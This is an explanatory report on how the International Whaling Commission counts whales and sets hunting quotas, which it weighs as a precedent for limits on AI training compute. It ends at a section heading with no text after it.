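# Whale Hunting Quotas as a Precedent for Limits on AI Training Compute

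## Whale quotas and limits on AI training: the basics

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is the treaty body that sets international limits on whale hunting. Where indigenous communities hunt for food, it bases the limits on counts of the whales and estimates of how fast they can breed. AI policy researchers have discussed limiting the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system. Such a limit would need a number and an agreed way of revising it later. Governments already do this for whale quotas. The comparison appears to be new. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long study of how AI could be regulated through hardware, devotes an appendix to a different analogy, with uranium.

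### The Commission and the two kinds of whaling

The IWC works under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, a 1946 treaty meant to conserve whale stocks so that a whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. The IWC's main duty is to keep the treaty's Schedule up to date. The Schedule sets legally binding catch limits, hunting seasons and whale sanctuary boundaries. Changing it requires three quarters of the votes, while an ordinary resolution requires a simple majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). Member governments carry out the decisions through their own national laws. The IWC had 89 member governments when it last met, in Hobart, Tasmania, in September and October 2026, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

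The IWC takes advice from its Scientific Committee, which has up to 200 whale biologists, many of them nominated by member governments. The committee judges how a population is doing and whether a given catch would harm it, and the government representatives on the Commission set the catch limits. The full committee met every year until recently. It has now moved to a two-year cycle, and in the first round a smaller steering group continued to examine and endorse population estimates between full meetings (IWC, 2026). Other whale scientists therefore have to accept a survey team's count before it is used to set a limit.

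Commercial whaling and subsistence whaling fall under separate rules. In 1982 the IWC voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986. Paragraph 10(e) of the IWC's *The Schedule* imposes the ban by setting the commercial catch limit for every stock at zero. The same paragraph committed the IWC to reassess the ban by 1990. The ban remains in force, and at Hobart, Grenada withdrew a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. The ban does not bind Norway and Iceland, which hunt under formal objections, or Japan, which left the IWC in 2019. In 1994 the IWC accepted a formula for setting commercial limits if the ban ends, but it has never used the formula because members could not agree on an inspection scheme to go with it.

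Aboriginal subsistence whaling is the IWC's term for hunting by indigenous communities for food and culture. Communities in Greenland, Russia, the United States and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines practise it. The IWC sets quotas above zero for these hunts and renews them on scientific advice, so this is the part of the whaling system that could serve as a model for limits on AI training.

### Two populations and their limits

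The bowhead whales of the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas live in Arctic waters around Alaska. Native hunters from Alaska take them, and so do hunters from Chukotka, the Russian region across the Bering Strait. Eastern North Pacific gray whales travel much further, between feeding grounds in the Arctic and calving lagoons in Baja California, Mexico. The IWC lists two groups of hunters for them, the native people of Chukotka and of Washington State (the Makah tribe). Chukotkan hunters take nearly all of the catch, which averaged 125 whales a year from 2008 to 2017, about as many as the limit then allowed. The US decision in the Federal Register (2024) allows the Makah to kill at most 25 whales over ten years.

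The limits cover both strikes and landed whales. A strike is a hit with a harpoon or other whaling weapon, and a whale is landed when the hunters bring it in. Some whales escape after being struck, and some of those presumably die, so a limit on landed whales alone would not count those deaths.

For the bowheads, the limits for 2026–2031 are 67 strikes a year and 336 whales landed over the six years. The yearly limit allows 402 strikes in total, so the landing limit would stop the hunt first only if fewer than about one in six struck whales escaped or sank. The landing limit for the seven years 2019–2025 was 392, and some press reports mistakenly give that figure for the new period. Naiden (2024), writing in *The Arctic Sounder*, does so in the same sentence as a yearly figure of 56, which comes to 392 over seven years but 336 over six.

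Hunters can exceed the annual limit of 67 strikes by carrying forward unused strikes from the three previous quota periods. In any one year, they can add up to half of the annual limit. For 2026 this adds 33 strikes, for a total of 100, according to *Whaling Provisions; Aboriginal Subsistence Whaling Quotas* (2026), a notice from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for the hunt. The United States and Russia share the quota by an understanding between them. NOAA has assigned 93 of the 100 strikes to the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, which divides them among 11 villages. Carried-forward strikes do not raise the landing limit of 336, so a year with many strikes uses up more of it.

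The IWC set the current gray whale limit in 2018. Its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* limits landings to 980 whales over 2019–2025, with no more than 140 strikes in any one year and a similar allowance for carrying strikes forward. In 2024 the IWC extended all the subsistence limits for six years at the same level, which keeps the gray whale limit at 140 strikes a year until 2031. If the landing total shrinks in proportion to the shorter period, as it did for bowheads, the new total is 840 whales.

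The 2024 extension was the first under a procedure that is close to automatic. In 2018 the IWC agreed that subsistence limits would roll over every six years if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the stock, no country concerned has asked for a change on grounds of need, and the countries have kept to the agreed timetable and are continuing the hunt as before. The committee bases its advice on a Strike Limit Algorithm, a formula for each hunt that turns population estimates and past catches into a safe number of strikes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the renewal went through "without rancor or debate", although the issue had divided the IWC for years.

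### Estimates, intervals and growth rates

An abundance estimate is a calculated number of whales in a population, not a full count. For eastern North Pacific gray whales, observers on the California coast count the animals swimming south each winter, and a statistical model then allows for the whales they missed, including those that passed at night. In early 2026, observers counted 2,534 whales during the watches that were good enough to use. Lang, Eguchi and Weller (2026) used these counts to estimate a population of 17,750 in *Abundance of Eastern North Pacific Gray Whales 2025/2026*.

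They also gave a 95% interval, from 15,930 to 20,530. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true number lies in that range. The interval covers errors that the model includes, such as chance variation in how many whales the observers spot, but not mistakes in the model's assumptions. If a larger share of the whales started passing before the watch began, the estimate would be too low, and the interval could be just as narrow.

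The maximum growth rate, R<sub>max</sub>, is the fastest a population can grow in a year. For gray whales the usual estimate is 6.2%, with a range of 3.2% to 8.8%. At 6.2%, 10,000 gray whales could become at most about 10,620 in a year. The rate gives a rough idea of how much hunting a healthy population can absorb, and it also helps check the counts. The latest population estimate is 38% higher than the previous winter's. Breeding alone can't explain that increase, so Lang and colleagues conclude that something other than births and deaths is affecting the numbers. NOAA Fisheries' *West Coast Gray Whale Estimate Shows Increase, New Count Determines* (2026) therefore recommends using the estimates to follow trends over time, not to determine the exact number of whales at a given date.

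Whale quotas depend on more than the number of whales. The IWC cut the bowhead limit to zero in 1977 because it doubted that the hunt was sustainable. It raised the gray whale landing total from an average of 124 whales a year for 2013–2018 to 140 a year from 2019, a decision it took when the most recent population estimates were near their peak. The limit stayed in place even though the estimated population fell by about half, from 27,270 in the winter of 2015/16 to 12,890 in 2024/25.

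This was less careless than it sounds. When the IWC renewed the limit in September 2024, the newest estimate was above 19,000 whales, and the lowest one came the following winter. The committee's scientists had also considered the die-off that began in 2019. *Update on the status of gray whales since the 2020 Implementation Review* reported that such events were proving larger and more frequent than earlier tests had assumed, but that the Strike Limit Algorithm still performed well in preliminary checks and a special review before the regular one in 2026 did not seem necessary. The catch is also small, since 140 strikes are 1.1% of even the lowest population estimate, far below the maximum growth rate. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the population is not growing at its maximum rate. NOAA Fisheries put the number of calves in 2025 at 85, the lowest on record and fewer than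 the strikes the limit allows. Still, the limit depends on a judgement about whether the hunt does harm, and a falling count is only one input to that judgement.

### Training compute and why regulators look at it

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights as the model works through large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The total depends on the number of weights, the amount of data, how many times training repeats the same data, and the training method. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

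Regulators care about what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. A capability estimate is a measurement of this. It may come from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), from trials on realistic work, or from experts who grade the results. Compute is only an indirect measure of capability. Regulators find it attractive partly because models have tended to improve predictably as developers used more of it, and partly for practical reasons. Sastry and colleagues point out that large training runs are hard to hide, since they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A government can keep chips from a buyer, but it can hardly do the same with an algorithm that anyone can copy. Computing operations are also easy to count, and very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce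 them.

The same paper states that compute alone does not determine what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and some specialised systems could be dangerous with little compute. It mentions direct measurement of capabilities as an emerging alternative.

Rules about compute come in three forms, and public discussion often runs them together.

- A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the developer of a general-purpose model has to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The developer may still train the model.
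- A compute cap is an amount that no single training run may exceed. Sastry and colleagues discuss one way to enforce a cap, which is to build chips with physical limits on how they connect to one another, so that nobody can join enough of them together for a forbidden run.
- A compute quota is a total allowance for a period, which governments may divide among developers or countries. An invented example would be 10²⁷ FLOP for one company for one year.

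Suppose this company plans three training runs in the year, each using 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the European threshold, it could do all three, with extra duties each time. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per run, it could also do all three. Under a quota of 10²⁷ FLOP for the year, it could do two and would have to shrink or postpone the third. The bowhead limit is a quota in this sense, with a total for the period, a division between two countries, and rules for any unused part.

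### The question in two parts

Whether whale quotas are a usable precedent depends on two questions, and the answers could differ.

Whether governments can set a limit from a measured trend depends on who does the measuring, what formula turns the measurement into a limit, and whether governments will accept the result when it is unwelcome. Whaling regulation offers decades of experience with these questions, including the zero quota of 1977 and the gray whale limit that did not change.

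The gray whale survey gives some idea of how well the trend in AI capability might have to be measured before a limit could be based on it. The survey's unit, one whale, means the same thing now as it did in 1967. The 95% interval for its latest estimate runs from 10% below the central figure to 16% above it. And when the estimate rose 38% in one year, scientists could tell that the population had not really grown by that much, because gray whales cannot breed that fast. There is no obvious counterpart to this last check for AI. If a capability estimate rose as much in a year, the cause could be either an error in the test or real progress.

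## How whales are counted and how wrong the counts can be

### From 2,534 whales to 17,750

NOAA scientists count migrating gray whales from Granite Canyon, a field station on the coast south of Monterey. Pairs of observers watch for blows, the puffs of breath that whales release at the surface. *Abundance of Eastern North Pacific Gray Whales 2024/2025* (Eguchi, Lang and Weller, 2025) describes a day of six 90-minute shifts, from 7:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m.

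Fifteen observers watched for 302 hours between 5 January and 13 February 2026 and counted 2,563 whales. Lang and colleagues left out groups swimming north, and shifts that fog, rain or other problems had cut to less than an hour. That left 2,534 whales in 294 hours.

Observers miss some of the whales that pass during a watch. To estimate how many, two teams watched the same water independently in the winters of 2009/10 and 2010/11. If both teams had seen every whale, their counts would have matched, so larger differences between the counts meant that the teams had missed more whales. Scientists used these data to estimate how the chance of seeing a whale depends on visibility, sea conditions and the individual observer. If the chance is 80%, a count of 40 suggests that about 50 whales passed. The scientists apply the same estimates to later winters, when only one team watched.

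The scientists then estimate how many whales passed during the hours without observers. They assume that no whales pass on 1 December or 28 February, and they fit two curves to the daily numbers in between. One is a bell curve that peaks on 15 January, the middle of the season. The other is a flexible curve (a spline) that can take almost any shape to match the counts. For each day the program uses whichever curve fits better, then adds up the days to get a total for the season. In 2025/26 the watch started about a week later than usual, so the estimate for December comes entirely from the fitted curve.

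Finally, the scientists multiply the total by 1.0875 to correct for the night. They base this factor on earlier work that used heat-sensing cameras to compare how fast whales pass by day and by night. Without the correction, the estimate for 2025/26 would be about 16,300 instead of 17,750.

The final figure is seven times the number of whales in the analysed watches, mostly to account for hours when nobody was watching. The analysed watches cover about one in seven of the season's 2,160 hours.

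The estimates also change after publication. The model uses some of the same parameters, such as the average chance of seeing a whale, for every winter since 2006/07, so adding a new season slightly changes the estimates for earlier ones. NOAA first estimated the 2022/23 population at 14,526, then revised it to 14,770 in the 2025 report and 14,590 in the 2026 report. The estimate for 2023/24 went from 19,260 to 19,730 and then to 19,600.

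These revisions are under 3%, but a change of method can alter an estimate by more. The winter of 2006/07 is the only one with results from both the older method and the current one, and the two estimates, 19,126 and 20,710, differ by 8%. Within the older series, the first 16 estimates used one set of correction factors and the next seven used another, according to Allen and Angliss in *Alaska Marine Mammal Stock Assessments, 2011*. Laake, Punt and colleagues re-analysed all 23 seasons together in *Gray whale southbound migration surveys 1967–2006*.

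### Counting bowheads from the ice

Each spring, bowheads pass the town of Utqiaġvik in northern Alaska along leads, channels of open water in the sea ice. The census crew builds a perch on the ice at the edge of a lead and counts from about mid-April to the end of May. According to the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *Ice-Based Census*, three observers at a time watch for two to four hours. They fix each whale's position with a theodolite, a surveyor's instrument for measuring angles, and plot it on a map. This helps them tell a new whale from one already counted.

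Many bowheads pass under the ice or too far out to see, so the crew also uses hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the sea floor. When several hydrophones pick up the same call, scientists can work out where the whale was. They then calculate what share of the calls came from beyond about 2.5 miles, which is as far as observers can see. If that share were a fifth, the observers could have seen at most four whales in five, and the scientists would raise the visual count by a quarter. The first counts had no such correction, which helps explain why the estimate behind the zero quota of 1977 was far too low.

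The IWC requires a new bowhead estimate at least every ten years. This is hard to guarantee because the ice census succeeds only once in two or three attempts, according to the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *The Towline* (2025).

The long-term trend is fairly clear. NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024) gives a growth rate of 3.7% a year from 1978 to 2011, from about 5,000 whales to 16,820. Individual estimates are much less certain. In 2011, scientists also estimated the population from aerial photographs, by recognising individual whales and counting how many reappeared. They got 27,133, which is 61% more than the ice census for the same year. The IWC's Scientific Committee preferred the ice-based figure because its stated margin of error was much smaller. That choice is reasonable only if the stated margins are right, and they don't account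 for mistakes in the assumptions behind the estimates.

The 2019 ice census went badly. The leads were closed in the early weeks, when many whales probably passed, and later were so wide that some whales swam by out of sight. The perch was unusually low, hunters' motorboats probably disturbed the whales, and the crew had no hydrophones running, so the correction for distant whales had to come from earlier years. *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate* (Givens, George and colleagues, 2021) put the population at 12,505 whales, with a 95% interval from 7,994 to 19,560. This was a quarter below the 2011 figure, but Givens and colleagues did not conclude that the population had shrunk, because the survey had these problems, the whales landed that year seemed healthy, and aerial surveys had found many calves.

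A follow-up analysis, *Correcting the 2019 survey abundance of Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whales*, compared the number of passing whales at times with more and less boat noise. It raised the estimate by about 12%, to 14,025. An aerial survey in summer 2019 gave an estimate of 17,175. The Scientific Committee accepted both figures for use in setting strike limits, although NOAA Fisheries thinks both are probably too low. NOAA's weighted average of the two is 15,229.

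In spring 2025, observers on the ice counted more whales than in any earlier census. John Citta, the biologist who led the count, said in KTOO's *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales* (2025) that the final population estimate might be around 20,000 or more. The borough planned to have a preliminary figure by autumn 2026 and to submit it to the IWC in 2027. An aerial survey in summer 2025 recorded 332 bowheads, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Survey Counts Bowhead and Beluga Whales in the Beaufort Sea* (2026), but has not yet produced a population estimate. Citta worries that thinning ice will make the perch too dangerous to use. Scientists would then have to rely on aircraft, and the new estimates would not be directly comparable with the series that began in 1978.

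### Four winters of gray whale estimates

The bowhead intervals are wide, and scientists treat the estimates accordingly. The gray whale intervals are much narrower, and there the recent results contradict one another. Lang and colleagues give these figures:

| Winter | Estimate | 95% interval | Change from previous winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 14,590 | 13,300–16,020 | −16% |
| 2023/24 | 19,600 | 17,770–21,510 | +34% |
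| 2024/25 | 12,890 | 11,690–14,190 | −34% |
| 2025/26 | 17,750 | 15,930–20,530 | +38% |

The intervals for consecutive winters never overlap. If the estimates are accurate, the population grew by a third, shrank by a third and then grew by more than a third within three years.

A gray whale population can't grow fast enough to produce either of the two increases. At the maximum growth rate of 6.2%, the 12,890 whales estimated for 2024/25 could become about 13,690 in a year, not the 17,750 estimated for 2025/26. Even if the true number in 2024/25 was 14,190, the top of its interval, and the population then grew by 8.8%, the top of the range for R<sub>max</sub>, there would be about 15,440 whales, still below the bottom of the interval for 2025/26. The rise in 2023/24 is also too large to be possible under these assumptions. So in each of these two pairs of winters, at least one interval must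 not contain the true number.

A separate survey of calves supports the same conclusion. In spring, observers at Piedras Blancas, a lighthouse further down the coast, count mothers swimming north with their calves. In 2025 they saw 17 pairs in 399 hours. *Eastern North Pacific Gray Whale Calf Production 1994-2025* (Lang, Eguchi and Weller, 2025) uses this count to estimate a record low of 85 calves, with a 95% interval from about 56 to 120. (The memo's text gives the upper limit as 293.5, which in its table belongs to 2024.) The population estimate rose by 4,860 whales the following winter. Even if every calf had survived and no adult had died, the 85 births would explain less than 2% of that increase.

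Observers recorded 6.3 whales per hour in the analysed watches of 2024/25 and 8.6 in 2025/26, also a rise of 38%, so the model's corrections did not create the jump either. The later start may account for some of it, since the early days of the season tend to be quiet. For the rest, either more whales came past or the observers saw a larger share of them.

A rough calculation suggests how much too narrow the intervals might be. If the population had stayed constant over the four winters at the average of the four estimates, about 16,200 whales, the estimates' standard deviation of about 3,000 would be entirely error. That is roughly three and a half times the average standard error NOAA reports for them, which ranges from 640 to 1,160. Four winters are too few to establish that multiple precisely, and the population surely changed somewhat. Punt and Wade's *Population status of the eastern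 North Pacific stock of gray whales*, the source of the 6.2% ceiling, reported that the stated uncertainty of the survey estimates was biased, as earlier assessments had also found. Eguchi and colleagues list older increases that births and deaths cannot explain, such as a rise from 11,079 whales in the winter of 1971/72 to 17,365 the next winter.

Scientists can handle such noisy counts by fitting a model of births and deaths to the whole series. The modelled population cannot jump by a third in a year, so its estimates fall between the counts instead of following each one. Punt, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Updated Conditioning Results for the IWC Gray Whale Rangewide Operating Model* to estimate about 17,000 gray whales for 2024, which is below the 95% interval of the 2023/24 survey.

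### Looking for the cause

Something that differs from winter to winter must have caused these swings. Observers tend to underestimate the size of whale groups, for example, but if they always did so by 10%, the totals would be too low and the trend would still be right.

NOAA's scientists are considering several possibilities. The chance of seeing a passing whale may have changed since the two-team tests, which are now more than 15 years old. The IWC's Scientific Committee endorsed earlier estimates from this survey but noted that some of the correction factors, including those for missed whales and for the night, were out of date. The timing of the migration also shifts, so a curve that fits one season well may fit the next badly. In the 1970s, half of the season's sightings had usually come before 10 January. The halfway date was 25 January in 2023/24 and 21 January in 2024/25.

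Some whales may not pass Granite Canyon, which would make the estimates too low. Abstracts in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Range-Wide Gray Whale Science Symposium* (2026) describe whales that skip part of the journey to Mexico. One team is testing whether barnacles can show how common this is. A barnacle species that lives only on gray whales settles on them in the Mexican lagoons, so a whale without young barnacles probably did not go south that year.

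However, missed whales would explain the whole swing only if the population had already been 17,750 in 2024/25 and the survey had missed an extra 4,860 of them, 27% of the total. Far fewer have been documented. In northern Puget Sound, three to five whales have stayed through each of the last five winters, and NOAA Fisheries says tens of whales have left the usual route to spend time in San Francisco Bay and other places. More may go unnoticed, but a combination of several errors seems more likely.

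NOAA is now checking the survey by filming whale groups with drones and comparing the true group sizes with what the observers recorded. Infrared cameras can detect the whales' warm breath against the cold sea, even at night, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Gray Whale Population Abundance*. The scientists are also developing a new statistical method, which could change the whole series of estimates again.

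Researchers need these checks to learn why the estimate jumped, but they can already tell that the result is impossible if it implies that the population grew faster than its known maximum rate.

It does not show which estimate is wrong. The 2024/25 figure may be too low, the 2025/26 figure too high, or both. The ceiling also applies only to increases, and no comparable limit exists on how many whales can die in a bad year. The 34% fall in 2024/25 looks suspicious compared with the last two big die-offs, in which Punt and colleagues estimate average losses of 13% and 10% a year, but a fall that large is biologically possible.

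The check also needs frequent surveys with fairly narrow margins of error. Estimates from aerial photographs put the bowheads at 12,631 in 2004 and 27,133 in 2011, which would mean growth of about 11.5% a year, well above the theoretical maximum of 4% that NOAA uses for this population. But both estimates have such wide margins of error that much slower growth could fit them, so the comparison is only weak evidence that either is wrong. If NOAA had counted gray whales only once every ten years, the minimum the IWC requires for bowheads, it would have had a single estimate from these four winters and no sign that its margin of error was too narrow.

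## How a count becomes a catch limit

In the 1970s the IWC set commercial catch limits from its scientists' best estimates of how many whales there were and how fast they bred, but the scientists often could not agree on those estimates. They later replaced this method with formulas that allow for large errors in the counts, after testing the formulas on simulated whales.

### The New Management Procedure

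The IWC adopted its New Management Procedure in the mid-1970s. It relied on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a population can replace every year. An unhunted population grows until food or space runs short and births only match deaths. Its size at that point is its carrying capacity. Hunting leaves more food for the remaining whales, so births exceed deaths again and hunters can take the surplus. A very small population produces few calves, so the surplus is largest at a size between very small and carrying capacity. The Scientific Committee usually put that size at 60% of carrying capacity.

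At or above this level, the procedure allowed a catch of up to 90% of the maximum sustainable yield. Below it, the limit shrank by a tenth for every 1% that the population fell short, so it reached zero at 54%, which is 10% below 60%. The later commercial formula also used the 54% figure.

Suppose the carrying capacity is 20,000 whales. Hunters could take the full catch if there were 12,000 whales but nothing if there were 10,800. Few surveys are precise enough to distinguish between those two numbers. Even the latest gray whale estimate, which is precise for a whale survey, has a margin of error that wide. The scientists also needed the carrying capacity and the growth rate, but nobody had counted the whales before whaling began, so they had to work backwards from catch records.

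In *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, Kirkwood and Smith write that the Scientific Committee struggled to agree on the state of the stocks because the data were so uncertain. They call this one of the major reasons for the commercial moratorium of 1982.

### The Catch Limit Algorithm

The Scientific Committee spent the late 1980s and early 1990s developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. The IWC accepted its core formula for commercial whaling, the Catch Limit Algorithm, in 1994 but has never used it. Norway uses the algorithm for its own minke whale hunt, according to *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006).

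The IWC gave the scientists three aims: stable catch limits, a low risk of a stock falling below 54% of carrying capacity, and the highest continuing catch. Protecting the stock took priority. Kirkwood and Smith call the 54% level "essentially arbitrary" but consider it very cautious.

The algorithm needs only two kinds of data, the yearly catches since whaling began and the abundance estimates with their margins of error. It combines them in a simple population model:

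P<sub>t+1</sub> = P<sub>t</sub> − C<sub>t</sub> + 1.4184 μ P<sub>t</sub> (1 − (P<sub>t</sub>/P<sub>0</sub>)²)

P<sub>t</sub> is the number of whales at the start of year t, C<sub>t</sub> is that year's catch, P<sub>0</sub> is the number before whaling, and μ describes how productive the stock is. The last term is natural growth, which is zero when the population is at its original size. At 60% of that size, with μ = 0.02, the population grows by about 1.8% a year before subtracting the catch.

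Three quantities are unknown: the current population as a share of the original one (D), the ratio of the surveys' estimate to the true number (the bias), and μ. Scientists call D "depletion", although a high value means that the stock is hardly depleted. At the start, all combinations with μ between 0 and 0.05, D between 0 and 1, and the bias between 0 and 1.67 count as equally likely. For each combination, the program reconstructs the population's history from the catch record. The better this history matches the surveys, the more weight the combination gets.

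Each combination also gives a catch limit:

- If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero.
- If D is above 0.54, the limit is γμ(D − 0.54)P, where P is the current population and γ is normally 3.

For a population of 17,750, the latest gray whale estimate, with μ = 0.02, γ = 3 and D = 0.8, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 17,750, or about 277 whales. It falls to 64 at D = 0.6 and to zero at D = 0.54. The limit is also proportional to μ. Punt and Wade estimated a similar rate for gray whales at 4.6% a year, with a 90% interval from 2.2% to 6.4%, so the same count could lead to limits that differ almost threefold.

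In this example, natural growth at D = 0.8 is about 181 whales a year, which is less than the limit, so a full catch would shrink the population. At D = 0.6, growth is about 322 whales a year, five times the limit at that level, and the population would recover. Growth and catch are equal at about D = 0.75, whatever the value of μ, so a population hunted under this formula should settle at about three quarters of its original size. Aldrin and colleagues got similar results from simulations of the full algorithm, with typical levels of 73% to 76% after 300 years.

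### Two allowances for error

Each combination of values has its own limit, so the calculation produces a range of possible limits with a probability for each. The official limit is a percentile of that range. Aldrin and colleagues examine percentiles from about the 40th upwards. At the 40th, there is roughly a 40% chance, according to the model, that the official limit is higher than the one the formula would give with perfect knowledge.

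This puts the burden of proof on the whalers, who get a quota only when surveys show that the stock is sufficiently unlikely to be badly depleted. Without surveys, every value of D between 0 and 1 would remain equally likely. There would then be a 54% chance that the right limit was zero, so the 40th percentile would be zero.

The algorithm also widens the surveys' stated margins of error by multiplying the variance of every estimate by 16, which makes the standard error four times as large. For the latest gray whale estimate, this would widen the 95% interval from 15,930–20,530 to roughly 10,700–29,500. The four most recent winter estimates all fall inside the wider range. This survey's true errors seem to be about three and a half times the stated ones, so a factor of four would have been about right.

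The drawback is that the algorithm responds slowly to new surveys. It gives each survey only one-sixteenth of the weight its margin of error would imply, so a real collapse in the whale population would take longer to show up in the limit.

### Testing the rules on simulated whales

The scientists could not experiment on real whale stocks, so they wrote a program that simulated a stock and its management. It worked in four steps, which it repeated for each year:

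1. The program starts with a whale population of known size, with whales of different ages and both sexes.
2. In survey years, it generates an abundance estimate with a realistic error.
3. The rule calculates a catch limit from the estimates and the catch record, without access to the true population.
4. The program removes that number of whales, adds births, subtracts natural deaths and moves to the next year.

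Each trial covered 100 years, and the scientists ran it at least 100 times with different random errors. The easier trials used unbiased surveys and stocks that started at 99%, 60% or 30% of carrying capacity. The harder ones broke the assumptions behind the rules. Those that Aldrin and colleagues later repeated include:

- surveys that are always 50% too high or 50% too low
- catch records that contain only half of the whales caught
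- sudden disasters that halve the population, on average once every 50 years
- a carrying capacity that doubles or halves over a century
- surveys every ten years instead of every five.

The scientists compared the rules on how low the population fell, how many whales hunters caught, and how much the catch limits varied. They also recorded the lowest population at which each rule still allowed hunting, and how long the hunting delayed recovery.

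By 1991, five candidate rules were ready. The Scientific Committee found that all five performed satisfactorily and chose the best one, which the whale scientist Justin Cooke had designed. Kirkwood and Smith report that the rules differed much more in the hard trials than in the easy ones, even though their designers had meant all five to be cautious. So nobody could tell from a rule's design how cautious it would be in practice. Using a more realistic population model inside the rule did not necessarily help. Automatically lowering the limit when the data were imprecise did help.

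Simulation has limits as a test. Kirkwood and Smith point out that someone can almost always think of conditions under which a given rule fails, so the scientists have to judge which conditions are believable. Trials can also be too short. Aldrin and colleagues found that a simulated population could still be changing after 100 years, and extended their own trials to 300.

The trials were possible because biologists know roughly how whale populations behave. They may disagree about whether a stock grows at 1% or 4% a year, but they agree that it can't double in a year. To test a rule for AI training in the same way, researchers would need a comparable model of how capability responds to computing power.

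### Limits for subsistence hunts

The Catch Limit Algorithm is designed to set the largest safe catch, while a Strike Limit Algorithm is designed to give a community the number of whales it needs, as long as the stock can support it. Givens (2000), in *Strike Limit Algorithm optimisation*, describes a political process in which governments submit statements of their communities' nutritional and cultural needs and the IWC decides how much need to recognise. Its Scientific Committee then judges whether the stock can sustain that many strikes.

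The scientists also build a separate algorithm for each stock. There are only a few subsistence hunts, and the amount of data differs greatly between them, so a single rule would be too strict for some.

Givens describes one candidate program for bowheads, based on work by the fisheries scientists André Punt and Doug Butterworth. It finds the largest yearly catch that would let the population reach its most productive level within 20 years, or end that period no smaller than it is today. The program checks both conditions at chosen percentiles to allow for error. The limit is then the resulting catch or the recognised need, whichever is smaller.

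A healthy stock can grow or shrink considerably without changing the limit. Suppose a community needs 100 whales a year and the stock could support a catch of 400. If the stock halves and can support only 200, the limit is still 100. The count affects the limit only when the safe catch falls below the community's need.

Givens improved this candidate by combining its results with those of two other algorithms. He adjusted the combination so that its limits came as close as possible to those a manager with perfect knowledge would have set. In the simulations, this reduced the average penalty for missing those ideal limits by more than 90%. By making better use of the same data, the new version usually allowed more strikes while putting the stock at less risk.

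*Empirical estimation of safe aboriginal whaling limits for bowhead whales* describes another algorithm that the IWC considered. The algorithm allows enough strikes to meet a moderate need, but if need more than doubled, it would allow fewer strikes than needed towards the end of this century.

Scientists tested the bowhead and gray whale algorithms in simulations much like those for the commercial rule, that included biased surveys and different breeding rates. The simulations covered sudden disasters less thoroughly. For bowheads, disasters appeared only in some of the trials the committee considered less plausible, and those trials do not normally determine its advice.

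### When no new survey arrives

An old survey can keep its influence in the Catch Limit Algorithm as it ages. The population model carries the numbers forward by subtracting catches and adding growth. It doesn't include random good or bad years, so a 15-year-old estimate can still seem very informative about the present population. A separate rule therefore has to lower the limit as the data age, and the Revised Management Procedure includes such a phase-out.

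In Givens's test version for bowheads, the strike limit stayed the same until the next abundance estimate, unless need changed. He left out a phase-out for convenience and wrote that an algorithm for real use would need one. In 2020, the Scientific Committee also examined an interim allowance for the gray whale hunt, meant to keep some hunting legal if a survey came late.

The phase-out rule matters more for bowheads than for gray whales because the ice census often fails. Under a strict phase-out, hunters would lose food because of bad ice, even if the whales were doing well. Without any phase-out, nobody would have a strong reason to pay for the next survey.

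### The American formula

The United States has a much simpler formula for marine mammals, called potential biological removal. It gives the number of animals that people can remove each year, whether by hunting, with ships or in fishing gear, while still letting the population reach or keep a productive size:

potential biological removal = 20th-percentile count × ½ R<sub>max</sub> × recovery factor

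The 20th-percentile count is a deliberately low estimate. If the survey's margin of error is right, there is an 80% chance that the true number is higher. The recovery factor is 1 for a healthy population and can be as low as 0.1 for an endangered one.

For gray whales in 2025/26, the 20th-percentile count is about 16,920 and half of R<sub>max</sub> is 3.1%. Multiplying the two, with a recovery factor of 1, gives about 525 whales a year. For 2024/25, the published interval implies a 20th-percentile count of about 12,360, which gives 383 whales a year.

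The next table repeats this for four winters. For comparison, it also shows the result of putting each winter's estimate directly into the commercial catch formula, with μ = 0.02, γ = 3 and the 2015/16 estimate of 27,270 in place of the original population. The full Catch Limit Algorithm would instead use the whole series of surveys and give each one little weight.

| Winter | Population estimate | Commercial formula, raw estimate | Potential biological removal | IWC strike limit |
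|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 14,590 | 0 | 435 | 140 |
| 2023/24 | 19,600 | 210 | 583 | 140 |
| 2024/25 | 12,890 | 0 | 383 | 140 |
| 2025/26 | 17,750 | 118 | 525 | 140 |

Applied to the raw estimates, the commercial formula would have closed the hunt twice and reopened it each time. Counting errors would have caused at least part of these changes. Potential biological removal has no cut-off at 54%, and its limit never reaches zero here, but the limit still falls by a third and then rises by more than a third.

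The result stays well above the IWC limit throughout, and counting other human-caused deaths makes little difference. *Update on the status of gray whales since the 2020 Implementation Review* (2024) gives an average of 6.7 known deaths a year from ships and fishing gear in 2019–2021. The IWC's main model multiplies such deaths by four to allow for unseen ones, which gives about 27 a year. Adding the full 140 strikes brings the total to 167, below the lowest result of 383.

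### Why the gray whale limit did not change

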